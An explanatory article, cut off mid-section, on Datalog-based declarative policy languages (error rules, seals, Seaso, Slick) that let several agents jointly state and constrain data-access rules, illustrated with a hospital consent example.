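# Declarative policy languages for stating requirements on other agents' behaviour

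## What are these languages, and what must a reader know first?

A declarative policy language is a formal notation for stating which behaviour is acceptable, using rules that software can reason from. Organisations have long used such languages to control access to files and databases, usually with one administrator writing all the rules. A multi-agent system, in which people, organisations and programs act on their own behalf, may have no such administrator. Each agent then contributes its own rules, some of which concern what other agents do. A research group at the University of Amsterdam has designed languages for this situation, based on Datalog, a small logic language from database research.

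### The problem

Medical research is the standard example. A hospital holds patients' scans, a research institute wants to compute statistics over them, and a data scientist, Bob, would do the work. None of the three has authority over the others, and the patients, who have the most to lose, work for none of them. The hospital wants a say in who opens which file, the institute must honour its agreements with other hospitals, and Bob wants assurance before he starts that nobody will later call his work illegitimate.

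*Specification-Centric Multi-Agent Systems* (Esterhuyse, 2025) lists several existing arrangements of this kind, including an international registry for DIPG, a childhood brain tumour so rare that researchers can develop treatments only by pooling data from different hospitals. Esterhuyse does not expect negotiation to remove the conflict of interest between researchers and patients. Researchers want as much sensitive data as they can get, because small samples seldom give significant results. Patients want privacy, because even careful sharing leaves some risk, and a future insurer who learns of a serious illness may act on it. The parties have to compromise, and must do so again when a vendor leaves or the law changes.

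A single requirement is enough to carry most of the technical matter. Let data1 be a set of X-rays of a patient called Amy:

> Bob may read data1 only if Amy, whom it concerns, has consented.

This simplifies the law. Under Article 6(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on personal data, consent is one of several grounds that can make processing lawful. Others include contracts and legal duties. A hospital might well require consent anyway.

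The harder part of the requirement is that Amy must consent to the processing of her X-rays. *Cooperative Specification via Composition Control* (Esterhuyse and van Binsbergen, 2024) illustrates the problem in eFLINT, a language for expressing legal norms in executable form. In its example, three agents write one set of rules together. An administrator defines processing, and a legal expert adds the notion of consent. Dan, who wants the data, then adds one line saying that he processes Amy's X-rays and another saying that Amy consents to it. The two lines have exactly the same standing in eFLINT. Dan should not be able to grant Amy's consent, but nothing in the shared rules prevents him from doing so. The rules therefore also need to require that the statement of Amy's consent come from Amy.

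Confidentiality adds a further difficulty. For example, a list of the people who consented to a study at a cancer clinic is also a list of cancer patients. *JustAct* (2024) is the first paper on a framework in which agents justify each action with policy messages that anyone can audit. It notes that in healthcare the norms themselves may be private, whereas the usual access-control tools assume that rules are public.

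### "Declarative" and "policy"

A declarative text states the conditions that must hold, but not how to check them or bring them about. A procedure for the hospital's server might look up the file, find its patient, search the consent table, and refuse if the search fails. The declarative version is the sentence about Bob, data1 and Amy, in a notation precise enough for a machine. Because it contains no procedure, different agents can use the same text for different purposes. Bob can work out whose consent is still missing, the hospital can decide on a request, and an auditor can judge last year's log. Esterhuyse treats all of these as the question of whether the rules accept a given behaviour. Declarative rules are also easy to combine, since each fragment has a meaning by itself and putting two people's rules into one file gives another set of rules.

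The word "policy" has several meanings. In reinforcement learning, it is the function, usually learned, by which an agent picks an action in each situation. An agent cannot violate such a policy, because the policy is whatever the agent does. In the Amsterdam work, a policy is a finite set of written rules from which facts follow, including facts about what agents do, and an agent can ignore it. Usage varies even among rule languages. In XACML, a popular standard for access control, policies are closer to instructions for the system that decides whether to grant access.

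A fact is a statement, such as "bob reads data1", that a policy makes true or leaves untrue. *JustAct+* (Esterhuyse, Müller and van Binsbergen, 2025) treats a fact as a yes-or-no question whose answer always depends on the policy being asked about. If Bob writes a policy that simply states that Bob reads data1, the fact is true in that policy whether or not anybody has opened the file. Connecting such answers to real events requires additional mechanisms.

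### Reading Datalog

A Datalog program is a set of rules. Each rule has a conclusion, then the sign `:-`, which means "if", then one or more conditions with commas between them, which mean "and". A rule without conditions asserts its conclusion outright. Names that begin with a small letter stand for particular things, and names that begin with a capital are variables. The following program adapts an example from Esterhuyse and van Binsbergen:

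```
no-access(bob, data1).
access(bob, data1).
bad(A) :- no-access(A, D), access(A, D).
```

Evaluation starts with no true facts. In the first round only the two unconditional rules apply, and they make `no-access(bob, data1)` and `access(bob, data1)` true. In the second round the last rule also applies, because substituting `bob` for `A` and `data1` for `D` turns its conditions into those two facts. This makes `bad(bob)` true. A third round adds no facts, so evaluation has reached the fixed point, where applying the rules again changes nothing. These three facts are everything the program makes true. Every other statement counts as false, including statements about things the program never mentions.

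A variable must take the same value throughout a rule. If somebody adds `access(dan, data1)`, then `dan` fits the second condition of the last rule, but `no-access(dan, data1)` is not true, so nothing bad follows about Dan.

The software treats `no-access` and `access` as unrelated strings, so both can be true of Bob at once without contradiction. Only the last rule connects them, and it only derives a further fact, `bad(bob)`, which has no consequences until the agents agree on some.

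The order of the rules doesn't affect the result, so it doesn't matter who contributes first. Evaluation in plain Datalog always ends, because the rules can only recombine the finitely many names already in the program. But when agents pool their rules, the set of conclusions can change. Suppose the hospital contributes the first and third rules above and Bob contributes the second. `bad(bob)` then follows only from the two contributions together. An agent who has checked only their own rules therefore doesn't know what the joint policy implies.

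### Negation

In plain Datalog a new rule can add true facts but never remove one. That changes once conditions may contain `not`. Esterhuyse and colleagues illustrate it with the weather:

```
sun :- not clouds.
```

Nothing in this program makes `clouds` true, so `sun` is true. If someone adds the rule `clouds.`, then `sun` is no longer true, even though the rule for `sun` hasn't changed. Logicians call this kind of reasoning non-monotonic. When several agents write a policy together, one agent's addition can therefore remove a conclusion that another agent was relying on.

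The condition `not clouds` holds when no rule makes `clouds` true. It does not require anybody to have looked at the sky. Consent works well under this reading, because silence then counts as refusal. The requirement about Bob and Amy fits into one general rule:

```
breach(P, D) :- reads(P, D), concerns(D, S), not consents(S, P, D).
```

P commits a breach over D if P reads D, D concerns S, and nothing establishes that S consents to P reading D. Given `reads(bob, data1)` and `concerns(data1, amy)`, the fact `breach(bob, data1)` follows. It no longer follows once Amy adds `consents(amy, bob, data1)`, but the same is true if Bob adds that line himself, or if nobody has recorded that data1 concerns Amy. In Slick, a Datalog-like policy language for rules that several agents contribute, such a rule would have `error` as its conclusion, and a policy in which `error` is true is invalid as a whole.

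Negation also complicates evaluation. In the two-line weather program, a naive evaluator would start with no true facts, derive `sun` in the first round because `clouds` was not yet true, and keep that wrong answer after `clouds` became true. Evaluators usually avoid this by finishing all the rules that could make `clouds` true before applying any rule that depends on its absence. This works as long as no fact depends on its own negation. In the rule `p :- not p`, neither truth value works for `p`, because if `p` is false, the rule makes it true, and if `p` is true, nothing supports it. Authors who don't know each other's rules can create such a loop by accident. Slick's evaluator then marks the affected facts as unknown and evaluates the rest as usual.

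### Preventing a breach and detecting one later

Deriving `breach(bob, data1)` does not stop Bob. Somebody, or some piece of software, has to act on the result.

Prevention, or ex-ante enforcement, makes the forbidden act impossible. The hospital's server checks for Amy's consent before it releases data1, and refuses Bob if there is none. Later detection, or ex-post enforcement, leaves the act possible, but monitoring or an audit reveals it afterwards so that somebody can correct or punish it. Esterhuyse and van Binsbergen count access control as prevention, along with model checking, which searches a system's possible states for forbidden ones. Their category of later detection includes runtime verification, which watches a program while it runs, and process mining, which reconstructs from event logs what an organisation actually did.

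If forbidden actions are prevented, agents can treat them as impossible when judging their risks. But prevention requires a gatekeeper between Bob and the data, and the hospital's server can't fill that role once Bob has a copy. Detecting violations afterwards requires a reliable record and somebody with leverage over the offender. These are often easier to arrange than a gatekeeper when the parties have no common superior, although an audit can't undo Bob's having seen Amy's X-rays. Esterhuyse and colleagues point out that later detection also allows a response, such as punishing the offender or restricting what agents may do from then on.

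The framework defines only which actions are permitted and leaves enforcement to whoever builds the system. In the prototype, an agent can take a forbidden action, but the software logs every event, and an auditor can find the misbehaviour in the log.

### How the work developed

This line of research begins with FLINT, a notation for modelling legal relationships, and its executable successor eFLINT, which van Binsbergen, Liu, van Doesburg and van Engers presented in November 2020. Esterhuyse, then a doctoral student under van Binsbergen, and Nina Verheijen, a master's student, tried to describe common data-sharing arrangements in eFLINT, but struggled because authors had little control over later additions. This led to Seaso, a small language that introduced the seal, a declaration that only named agents may add rules about a given kind of fact. No venue accepted the Seaso paper, but later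 work used its ideas. In June 2024 Esterhuyse, Müller and van Binsbergen presented *JustAct*, which used Datalog with negation as the policy language. The paper by Esterhuyse and van Binsbergen followed in October and dealt with composition control, the power a language gives an agent to restrict what others may add to a shared policy. Slick grew out of that research and became the main policy language of the extended article, *JustAct+*, whose first version went online on 31 January 2025 with a prototype in the programming language Rust. On 8 September 2025 Esterhuyse defended the thesis that connects this work. Esterhuyse is an author of everything in this line after eFLINT, so the case for the approach still rests largely on the work of its designers. The current version of the extended article comes with software from July 2026, which pairs the Rust implementation with a formal specification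 in Rocq, a proof assistant that checks the framework's theorems by machine.

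## How can one agent's rule make another's contribution invalid?

One agent's rule can restrict what another contributes if the agents have already agreed on a test of whether a policy is valid and promised not to add anything that makes the shared policy fail it. Any rule that affects the outcome of the test then also limits what the others may add. Esterhuyse and van Binsbergen define this for languages in general, then try out versions of Datalog that differ in how precisely one agent can restrict another.

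### Languages in general

Their abstract description of a language, which they call a language schema, has five parts:

- programs, the texts that agents can write
- models, the possible meanings of those texts
- a function that gives each program its model
- composition, written ∘, which joins two programs into one
- a validity test, which every program either passes or fails

A Datalog program is a set of rules, and its model is the set of facts those rules make true. Composing two programs combines their rules. Datalog has no built-in validity test, so the agents have to choose one.

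The agents then take turns. On its turn, an agent replaces the shared program p with p ∘ q, where q is its new contribution. Agents can add but not delete, and the same agent may have several turns. Since they have promised to keep the program valid, an agent may contribute q exactly when p ∘ q is valid. This permission covers only additions to the program, and a valid program can still describe terrible behaviour if nobody has written a rule against it.

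### Refinement and control triples

A toy language shows how an addition can leave a program's meaning unchanged and still restrict other people. A program in this language is a set of natural numbers, and its model is the largest number in the set, or 0 if the set is empty. Composition merges two sets. A program is valid if none of its numbers divides another. Suppose Amy starts with {5, 6}, Bob adds {13}, and Amy adds {11}. The result, {5, 6, 11, 13}, is valid and its model is 13.

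Amy's 5 looks pointless at first, because {6} by itself already has the model 6. It matters only if Bob wants to add 10:

| Program | Model | Valid? |
|---|---|---|
| {6} | 6 | yes |
| {5, 6} | 6 | yes |
| {6, 10} | 10 | yes |
| {5, 6, 10} | 10 | no, because 5 divides 10 |

Adding 5 to {6} is an example of a refinement. A program p2 refines p1 if p1 and p1 ∘ p2 are both valid and have the same model. A refinement changes nothing about what the program currently means, but it can reduce the additions that remain possible. When it does, it gives rise to a control triple, which consists of three programs (p1, p2, p3) that meet these conditions:

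1. p2 refines p1.
2. p1 ∘ p3 is valid.
3. p1 ∘ p2 ∘ p3 is invalid.

All three hold for ({6}, {5}, {10}), as the table shows. An agent about to contribute p1 who expects somebody to add an unwelcome p3 can prevent this by contributing p1 ∘ p2 instead. Requiring p2 to be a refinement ensures that it only restricts later authors and leaves describing the world to p1.

In a language without control triples, agents can't restrict one another in this way. But having control triples doesn't guarantee that agents can forbid what they care about. Amy's 5 also rules out 15, 20 and 25, even if she doesn't mind them, and Bob can work out that 10 is forbidden but not why. Esterhuyse proposes the set of all control triples as a "measure" (his quotation marks) of composition control. The toy language has infinitely many control triples, yet an agent can forbid numbers only through divisibility.

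The order of contributions also determines which one is forbidden. If Bob had added 10 before Amy added 5, her 5 would have been forbidden instead. The set {5, 6, 10} is invalid whichever number came last, just as the order of the rules in Datalog makes no difference to the facts. But the promise to preserve validity restricts whoever moves last, so an agent who wants to exclude something has to act before it is added.

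### Datalog in which every policy is valid

The simplest validity test for Datalog accepts every policy. This version has no control triples, because nothing can meet the third condition. Amy can still contribute `no-access(amy, data1)`, which stays true whatever Bob adds, since adding to a plain Datalog policy never makes a true fact false. But she cannot prevent a fact from becoming true.

Suppose Amy deliberately leaves out `no-access(bob, data1)`. Bob sees only that the fact is missing, so he can't tell whether Amy wants it to stay false or has left it for him to fill in. Esterhuyse and van Binsbergen describe this as a lack of control for Amy and a lack of insight for Bob.

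### Datalog with error rules

In the next version, a policy is invalid if the fact `error` is true in it, and valid otherwise. The evaluator handles `error` like any other fact, and only the agents' agreement gives it a special significance. A rule with `error` as its conclusion is an error rule, and its conditions describe what makes a policy invalid. An agent who wants to prevent `a` and `b` from being true together writes `error :- a, b.`

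The following lines form a control triple in this version:

```
knows(amy, bob).            % p1
error :- knows(X, dan).     % p2
knows(amy, dan).            % p3
```

With p1 and p2 alone, the first round of evaluation makes `knows(amy, bob)` true. The error rule requires somebody who knows Dan, and nobody does, so evaluation ends with only that fact, as it does for p1 alone, and the policy is valid. p1 and p3 together make two facts true and are also valid. With all three lines, the first round makes both `knows` facts true. In the second round, substituting `amy` for `X` satisfies the error rule's condition, so `error` becomes true and the policy is invalid.

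An error rule applies however the forbidden fact comes about. Suppose that Bob doesn't write p3 but adds a general rule:

```
knows(amy, X) :- colleague(amy, X).
```

This is harmless until somebody adds `colleague(amy, dan)`. The policy then yields `knows(amy, dan)`, and with it `error`. A considerable advantage is that the author of the error rule doesn't have to foresee every way to derive that fact. But checking a contribution now requires computing what follows from the whole policy, whereas agents can check a seal from the text alone. Esterhuyse mentions Java's assertions as an inspiration. An assertion is a condition in the code that halts the program if it is false at run time.

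In this version, an agent can't distinguish between contributors. If Amy adds `error :- no-access(bob, data1)`, neither Bob nor anyone else may then make `no-access(bob, data1)` true. This is a serious problem for consent. Amy could use an error rule to stop Dan from inventing her consent to the processing of her X-rays, but the same rule would stop her from giving it.

### Datalog in which rules name their contributors

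The remedy is a convention that the first argument of a rule's conclusion, if it has any, must name the agent who contributed the rule. Only Amy can then contribute a rule that concludes `consents(amy, bob, data1)`. Esterhuyse and van Binsbergen built this convention into a separate version of Datalog, while Esterhuyse's thesis treats it as an additional agreement among the agents, who keep using the version with error rules.

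The example in the thesis is a vote. Amy contributes two lines:

```
votes-for(amy, bob).
error :- votes-for(X, X).
```

The only true fact is `votes-for(amy, bob)`. `X` can't stand for both Amy and Bob at once, so the policy is valid. It remains valid if Bob adds `votes-for(bob, dan)`. If Dan adds `votes-for(dan, dan)`, however, the error rule applies with `dan` for `X`, and the policy becomes invalid. Dan can't avoid the error by writing `votes-for(amy, dan)`, because that conclusion names Amy as its contributor, so he can get a vote only if another agent contributes it. Amy could also write `error :- votes-for(dan, bob)`, which would bar only Dan from voting for Bob.

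Such rules are easy to get wrong. In the 2024 paper's example, Amy contributes `no-access(amy, amy, data1)` together with an error rule whose condition is `no-access(X, X, data1)`. Her own fact meets that condition when `X` is `amy`, so her contribution is invalid before Bob does anything. The thesis uses the vote as its example instead.

The first argument also has to be an actual name and not a variable. Otherwise Dan could grant himself every patient's consent in one line, given that the hospital has recorded whom each data set concerns:

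```
consents(S, dan, D) :- concerns(hospital, D, S).
```

The convention makes facts longer. If Amy wants to assert that Bob has access to data1, she has to write `access(amy, bob, data1)`, with her own name first. Somebody also has to check that a line naming Amy came from her. In the later JustAct prototype, software does part of this checking by adding to each agent's message a fact that records who says what.

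A more basic difficulty is that `error` has no arguments, so anybody can contribute an error rule about anybody. If Bob hasn't voted yet, Dan could stop him from voting for anyone by adding `error :- votes-for(bob, X)`. Naming contributors lets agents refer to one another in their rules, but it doesn't give Amy more authority than Dan.

### The consent requirement as an error rule

The rule about Bob and Amy's X-rays derived a `breach` in its earlier form. As an error rule that respects the naming convention, it becomes:

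```
error :- reads(P, D), concerns(hospital, D, S), not consents(S, P, D).
```

Only the conclusion and the `concerns` condition have changed. `concerns` needs an extra argument for the hospital, because the hospital's records determine whose X-rays these are. `reads` and `consents` don't need one, because Bob reports his own reading and Amy gives her own consent.

None of the versions of Datalog described so far can express this requirement, because they have no `not`. If Bob's reading made `error` true when Amy had not consented, `error` would still be true after she did. Esterhuyse therefore writes the requirement in Slick and in the earlier language Seaso, which both have negation. Each access in his version also has a place for its context, so later contributors can add details, such as the time, without anyone rewriting the original rule.

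Suppose the hospital begins by contributing the error rule and the line `concerns(hospital, data1, amy)`. The policy has one true fact and is valid. Bob now wants to add `reads(bob, data1)`. Evaluation would go as follows:

1. The unconditional rules make `concerns(hospital, data1, amy)` and `reads(bob, data1)` true.
2. No rule can make `consents(amy, bob, data1)` true, so it counts as false.
3. With `bob` for `P`, `data1` for `D` and `amy` for `S`, all the conditions of the error rule hold, and `error` becomes true.

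Bob may not make this contribution. Suppose that Amy has her turn first and adds `consents(amy, bob, data1)`. The policy then has two true facts, and it is valid because nobody reads anything. If Bob now adds the same line as before, the result is different:

1. The unconditional rules make `concerns(hospital, data1, amy)`, `consents(amy, bob, data1)` and `reads(bob, data1)` true.
2. Under the same substitution, the first two conditions of the error rule hold, but `not consents(amy, bob, data1)` does not.
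3. No other substitution fits, so evaluation ends without `error`, and the policy is valid.

The naming convention prevents Bob from contributing Amy's consent along with his reading, since the consent fact names Amy. Without the convention, his contribution would produce exactly the facts of the valid policy, and the error rule would not apply. Bob can write `consents(bob, bob, data1)`, but this doesn't help him, because the error rule requires the consent of the person the data concerns. If the hospital had stated that data1 also concerns another patient, Eve, the rule would also apply with `eve` for `S`, and Bob would need consent from both Amy and Eve.

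Because the policy has to be valid after every turn, Amy must consent before Bob reads. That is the desired order here, but the same principle can work against her. Suppose the hospital wants to let patients change their minds, and adds another error rule before anybody has read anything:

```
error :- reads(P, D), withdraws(S, P, D).
```

If Amy withdraws her consent before Bob reads data1, he may no longer add his line. But if his reading is already in the policy, her withdrawal would make `error` true, so she may not add it. The hospital could avoid this by recording when each reading and withdrawal took place, but the rules would be more complicated.

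Requirements that somebody should do something run into a related problem. The extended JustAct article gives a small policy in Slick, where `if` replaces the sign `:-`:

```
error if not bob reads data1.
```

This policy is invalid by itself, and becomes valid once somebody adds the statement that Bob reads data1. Agents who promise to keep the shared policy valid therefore cannot contribute the rule until that statement is there. They can use error rules to forbid future additions, but not to require them.

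### The kinship with answer-set programming

Answer-set programming had a similar device, the constraint, long before error rules. An answer-set program describes a problem, and each of its answer sets is a collection of facts that represents one solution. A program may have many answer sets or none. A constraint is a rule without a conclusion, and no answer set may satisfy all of its conditions. In a program that plans night shifts, for example, a constraint could exclude every rota in which the same nurse works two nights in a row. *DES*, a paper on a test problem for reasoning systems of this kind, points out that constraints can eliminate solutions but never introduce new ones.

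*On Establishing Robust Consistency in Answer Set Programs* (2022) describes a way to turn a constraint into an ordinary rule. To exclude solutions in which `a` and `b` are both true, the programmer introduces a new fact `z`, which occurs nowhere else, and writes:

```
z :- a, b, not z.
```

If `a` and `b` are true, `z` depends only on its own negation. This is the loop `p :- not p` again, in which neither truth value works, so no answer set can contain both `a` and `b`. If one deletes `not z` from the rule and writes `error` for `z`, the result is the error rule `error :- a, b.`

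The loop leaves the program with no solution, whereas the error rule only adds a fact to the solution. *Epistemic Logic Programs* (2023) explains that when no collection of facts can satisfy a program's constraints, the program is inconsistent and has no answer sets. If the hospital had written its requirement as a constraint, Bob's premature reading would leave him without any result. With the error rule, the evaluator still returns the facts that data1 concerns Amy and that Bob reads it, along with `error`. Bob can trace `error` back to the rule and the facts behind it. Esterhuyse separated validity from the model so that agents can examine, discuss and even contribute a policy that violates a constraint.

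A scenario in Alloy, a language for modelling software, shows what can happen when agents' combined requirements do not make a specification invalid. Alloy's analysis tool searches for situations that satisfy a specification, and Esterhuyse and van Binsbergen count a specification as valid if at least one exists. Amy requires that every conceivable consent can eventually occur. Bob requires that each piece of data concerns exactly one agent, and that only this agent can consent to its processing. Together, these requirements mean that any system with states can have only one agent. Nobody notices, because a system with one agent still satisfies the specification.

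Dan then adds that he and Amy are different agents and that he processes some data. No situation satisfies all of this, so his contribution is invalid, although the conflict is between Amy and Bob. The tool returns an empty result, which doesn't help him find the conflict. Error rules can also blame the wrong agent, because the last addition still fails, but Dan would at least have an `error` to trace.

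### Knowing in advance what others permit

Bob also benefits because he can read the hospital's error rule. Before opening any file, he can add his line to a private copy of the policy, run the evaluator, and find out that `error` would follow. The condition that involves `not` shows which statement is missing, and the naming convention shows that only Amy can supply it. Esterhuyse and van Binsbergen call this insight into what Amy permits, and regard it as the counterpart of her control over Bob. Their evidence consists of invented scenarios like those above. When they published the paper, nobody had implemented its extensions in an existing language, and they called for case studies.

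The insight is limited even in principle. If no error rule excludes a fact, Bob knows only that nobody has objected to it so far, perhaps because nobody has thought of it. While he is still preparing his work, somebody can add an error rule that blocks it. Once his line is in the shared policy, any error rule it would trigger is an invalid contribution, so he is safer.

Bob also needs to see the rest of the policy to do his check. The formal definition of cooperation doesn't guarantee this, since it doesn't specify how much of the shared program each contributor knows. In the cancer study, Bob would have to be given the confidential list of people who had consented.

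## Can a forbidden contribution be recognised from its text alone?

A forbidden contribution can be recognised from its text alone if the agents restrict who may write about a subject, rather than which facts may be true. Bob could then check his contribution without seeing the clinic's confidential list of people who consented. Esterhuyse and van Binsbergen add such restrictions to Datalog as seals. A seal reserves one type of rule for named agents, and an agent can check it by comparing names, without deriving any facts.

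### Seals in Datalog

This version of Datalog keeps the convention that the first argument of a conclusion names the rule's contributor. A rule's type is the word before the bracket. Take these three lines:

```
seal no-access except by amy.
no-access(amy, bob, data1).
no-access(bob, dan, data1).
```

The last line makes the program invalid because its type is `no-access` and its contributor, Bob, is not among the exceptions. A rule's conditions don't affect the result, so `no-access(bob, dan, X) :- private(hospital, X)` from Bob would break the seal even if the hospital had never called anything private. Bob may still use `no-access` as a condition in rules of other types.

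In the 2024 paper, a seal also applies to rules that are already in the program. If Bob had contributed his rule first, Amy could not have added her seal, because it would have made the program invalid. Esterhuyse changed this in his thesis, where a seal applies only to later contributions. Amy can then seal `no-access` at any time, and Bob's old rule stays in force.

A seal limits who can write rules of a type, but other agents can still affect which facts of that type are true. In an example adapted from the thesis, Amy seals `ready` so that only she can write rules for it, and then adds `ready(amy) :- votes(bob)`. Bob can now make `ready(amy)` true by contributing `votes(bob)`. He doesn't break the seal, because Amy wrote the rule that makes `ready(amy)` depend on his vote.

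The hospital could handle consent in the same way:

```
seal reads except by hospital.
reads(hospital, P, D) :-
    requests(P, D), concerns(hospital, D, S), consents(S, P, D).
```

Bob can add `requests(bob, data1)` whether or not Amy has already consented, but `reads(hospital, bob, data1)` becomes true only once she has. This needs neither an error rule nor `not`. However, `reads` now means "may read", so the policy cannot describe Bob reading data1 without consent. The rule is also too lenient if data1 concerns both Amy and Eve, because one consent satisfies it.

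### Drawing conclusions from part of a program

In plain Datalog, a fact that is true in part of a program is also true in the whole. It is much harder to know that a fact is false, because any unseen rule might derive it. Seals help here. Suppose Bob starts a program with these lines, which slightly adapt an example by Esterhuyse and van Binsbergen:

```
no-access(bob, bob, X) :- private(hospital, X).
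seal no-access except by bob.
```

If the whole program is valid, a reader who has seen nothing else can conclude that `no-access(amy, data1)` is false, because only a rule contributed by Amy could make it true and the seal excludes such rules. The reader can't tell whether `no-access(bob, bob, data1)` is true, because that depends on what the hospital has said about data1.

The thesis's change to seals weakens this kind of reasoning a little. If a seal binds only later contributions, a reader who finds one partway through a program also has to know which rules of that type came before it.

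### The clash between Amy and Bob in Alloy

A seal could also have helped Dan in the Alloy scenario, where his addition left no situation that satisfied the specification, and the tool couldn't point him to the conflict between Amy and Bob. The contributions came in this order:

1. Amy, the administrator, declares agents, data and states. In each state, agents may process data and consents may exist, and the system can step from one state to another.
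2. Bob, the legal expert, adds that each piece of data has exactly one subject, and that only the subject can consent to its processing.
3. Amy adds that every conceivable consent must be reachable from every state.
4. Dan adds that he and Amy are different agents and that he processes some data in some state.

Amy's second contribution conflicts with Bob's. Hers implies that the system can reach a state in which Amy consents to the processing of a piece of data, and another in which Dan consents to the processing of the same data. Bob's implies that whoever consents is the subject, so Amy and Dan would both be the subject, but Bob allows only one.

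This contradiction requires a state, a piece of data and two agents. Dan's small addition is the first to require all three.

Esterhuyse and van Binsbergen think Dan can do little about the tool's empty result except use another tool or look for a pattern in the situations that were possible before his turn. This is somewhat too pessimistic, because Alloy users can choose a solver that highlights a set of conflicting constraints. But even a perfect diagnosis wouldn't settle whose constraint should be overridden. Bob cannot overrule Amy about consent in Alloy, even though he is the legal expert.

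In the extended version of Alloy, every paragraph carries its contributor's name, and Bob includes this line in his contribution:

```
seal consent except by bob
```

Amy's constraint about reachable consents now fails at step 3 because it mentions `consent`. She can see her paragraph and the seal that excludes it, and can raise this with Bob before Dan writes anything.

The seal doesn't detect the contradiction, though. It would also stop Amy from adding a harmless constraint, such as one saying that all processing requires consent. Alloy constraints have no conclusion that a seal could single out, so any mention of the sealed name counts as a violation, which makes seals less precise than in Datalog. The seal also helps Dan only if Bob thinks to seal `consent` beforehand.

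The example works under the thesis's definition but not under the 2024 one, in which seals also apply to earlier paragraphs. Amy's opening declarations already mention `consent`, so Bob's seal would have made the program invalid as soon as he added it.

The rules for seals don't restrict who may seal what, so the legal expert has no more right to seal `consent` than anyone else. As with error rules, whoever contributes first has an advantage. In the thesis's version of Datalog, Dan could contribute `seal consents except by dan`, and from then on no patient could give consent.

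### Seaso

Esterhuyse had already built a language around seals, called Seaso. Contributors define types and write Datalog-like rules for them. An `emit` statement marks a type whose facts are undesirable, and a `seal` statement closes a type to further rules, even from the seal's author. The interpreter works from the text to check seals and other matters, such as whether two contributors have defined the same type differently.

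The following lines, adapted from the thesis, decide who counts as a party to some arrangement:

```
defn user(str). defn blacklisted(user). defn party(user).
rule party(U) :- U, !blacklisted(U).
rule blacklisted(user("Dan")).
seal party.
```

The first line defines users by their names and allows only users to be blacklisted or to be parties. The next line makes every user a party unless the user is blacklisted (`!` means "not"). If the program starts with these lines, no addition can make Dan a party. The seal prevents anyone from adding another way to become a party, the existing rule excludes blacklisted users, and additions cannot remove the line that blacklists Dan. Other contributors can still add users or blacklist more of them.

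Sealing a type therefore fixes its rules but not its facts. If a rule makes every user a founder, people who join later also become founders, even if somebody has sealed `founder`. Esterhuyse sketched a statement, `stop`, that would freeze the facts. With `stop founder`, only the people who were users at that point would be founders. The interpreter doesn't support `stop`, and enforcing it would take more than checking the text, because the software would have to work out who the founders are.

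The thesis tests Seaso by modelling data exchange in sixteen fragments, and the case study shows how easy it is to overestimate what a seal prevents. In one fragment, organisation A sends a function to organisation B, which applies it to its own data and returns the result. The fragment seals the roles involved, including `consumer` and `functionProvider`, and Esterhuyse concludes that later contributors can't consume results without providing functions. But a rule in an earlier fragment makes an agent a consumer whenever a `playRole` fact assigns that role, and `playRole` is never sealed. A later contributor could therefore make Dan a consumer who provides no function, without breaking any seal.

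Seaso is not entirely static either. Esterhuyse later fits it into his general account of cooperation, where a program is also invalid if it makes any fact of an emitted type true. Checking this requires evaluating the program.

### The qualities of a good language

After working with several languages, Esterhuyse listed seven qualities that he wanted in one for writing specifications together. He judged five languages by them:

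| Quality | Datalog | Alloy | eFLINT | Seaso | Slick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every question has one answer, true or false | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Additions can make true facts false as well as false facts true | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| A contradiction doesn't make the whole model useless | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| One can trace each true fact to the rules behind it | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
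| Arithmetic with whole numbers | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Evaluation always ends | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| A variable can match facts of different shapes | no | no | no | no | yes |

Esterhuyse treats the power to restrict other contributors separately, so it isn't on the list. Most of the qualities concern whether agents who agree on a text can also agree on its meaning and understand it. The last concerns flexibility. Suppose Amy defines an access as a pair of an agent and some data, and then defines consent in terms of accesses. If Bob later wants to distinguish accesses at different times, eFLINT gives him no good way to add the time.

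Each of these languages has four of the seven qualities, except Alloy, which has two, so the count alone is not enough to choose among the others. Some qualities are also incompatible. For a rule such as `p :- not p`, no language can give a true-or-false answer that both respects the rule and has an explanation, and Seaso gives up the true-or-false answer.

### Static and dynamic checks compared

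Seals can be checked statically, from the text of a contribution alone, whereas error rules are dynamic because they depend on the facts that follow from that text. The static check takes less computation, because the software only compares names and needn't evaluate the whole program again after each contribution.

The price is precision. Suppose Amy wants to let Bob vote for Dan but not for her. An error rule can express this, but a seal can only stop Bob from contributing votes altogether. A more detailed look at the text wouldn't solve the problem, because Bob could write:

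```
votes-for(bob, X) :- candidate(hospital, X).
```

Whether this is a vote for Amy depends on whether the hospital has listed her as a candidate, and that may change after Bob's turn. The hospital's original requirement, that a reading without consent makes the policy invalid, also depends on facts, so a seal can't express it.

Broken seals are easier to explain because an agent can always point to two lines, the seal and the rule that breaks it. With an error rule, the agent may have to follow a long chain of rules from several contributors, although in Datalog there is at least a chain to follow. Esterhuyse and van Binsbergen compare this difference to one in programming. A compiler can easily check Java's `private` keyword, which inspired seals, but checking that code obeys the laws of a Haskell type class (equations about how its operations behave) takes extensive testing or a theorem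 prover.

Using a seal requires anticipating which type others might misuse, and the seal then excludes their harmless rules along with the harmful ones. An error rule only requires knowing which outcome is unwanted. That is probably easier for a hospital, which can say what must not happen to its scans long before it knows what rules a data scientist will write.

An error rule about missing consent depends on a textual restriction on who may contribute that consent, so the extended version of eFLINT uses both kinds of check.

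### What exists as software

The 2024 extensions were conceptual when they appeared. The software list in Esterhuyse's September 2025 thesis includes interpreters for Seaso and Slick, but none for Datalog, Alloy or eFLINT with seals. Seaso's interpreter is public and comes with the case study's programs, so seals exist in working software, but only in a language its designer had largely moved on from by then.

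Later development moved towards dynamic checks. The Rust implementation in *JustAct+* uses Slick, a Seaso variant that drops both types and seals and relies on `error` instead.

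## How is validity computed when rules contradict each other or never stop?

When rules contradict each other, Slick's evaluator marks only the affected facts as unknown. If evaluation exceeds a fixed number of steps, the evaluator stops and makes `error` true, so the policy is invalid. Every policy therefore has a definite result that all agents can reproduce. However, the way the evaluator treats unknown facts lets one agent evade another's error rule.

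### Facts and rules in Slick

A Slick fact is a tree of strings. The smallest facts are single strings, such as `error`, and larger facts are lists of smaller ones. `bob reads data1` is a list of three strings, and `amy says (bob reads data1)` is a list whose third member is itself a list. Datalog reserves the first position for the name of a relation, but Slick doesn't, so authors can follow the word order of English:

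```
error if Person reads data1 and not amy trusts Person.
```

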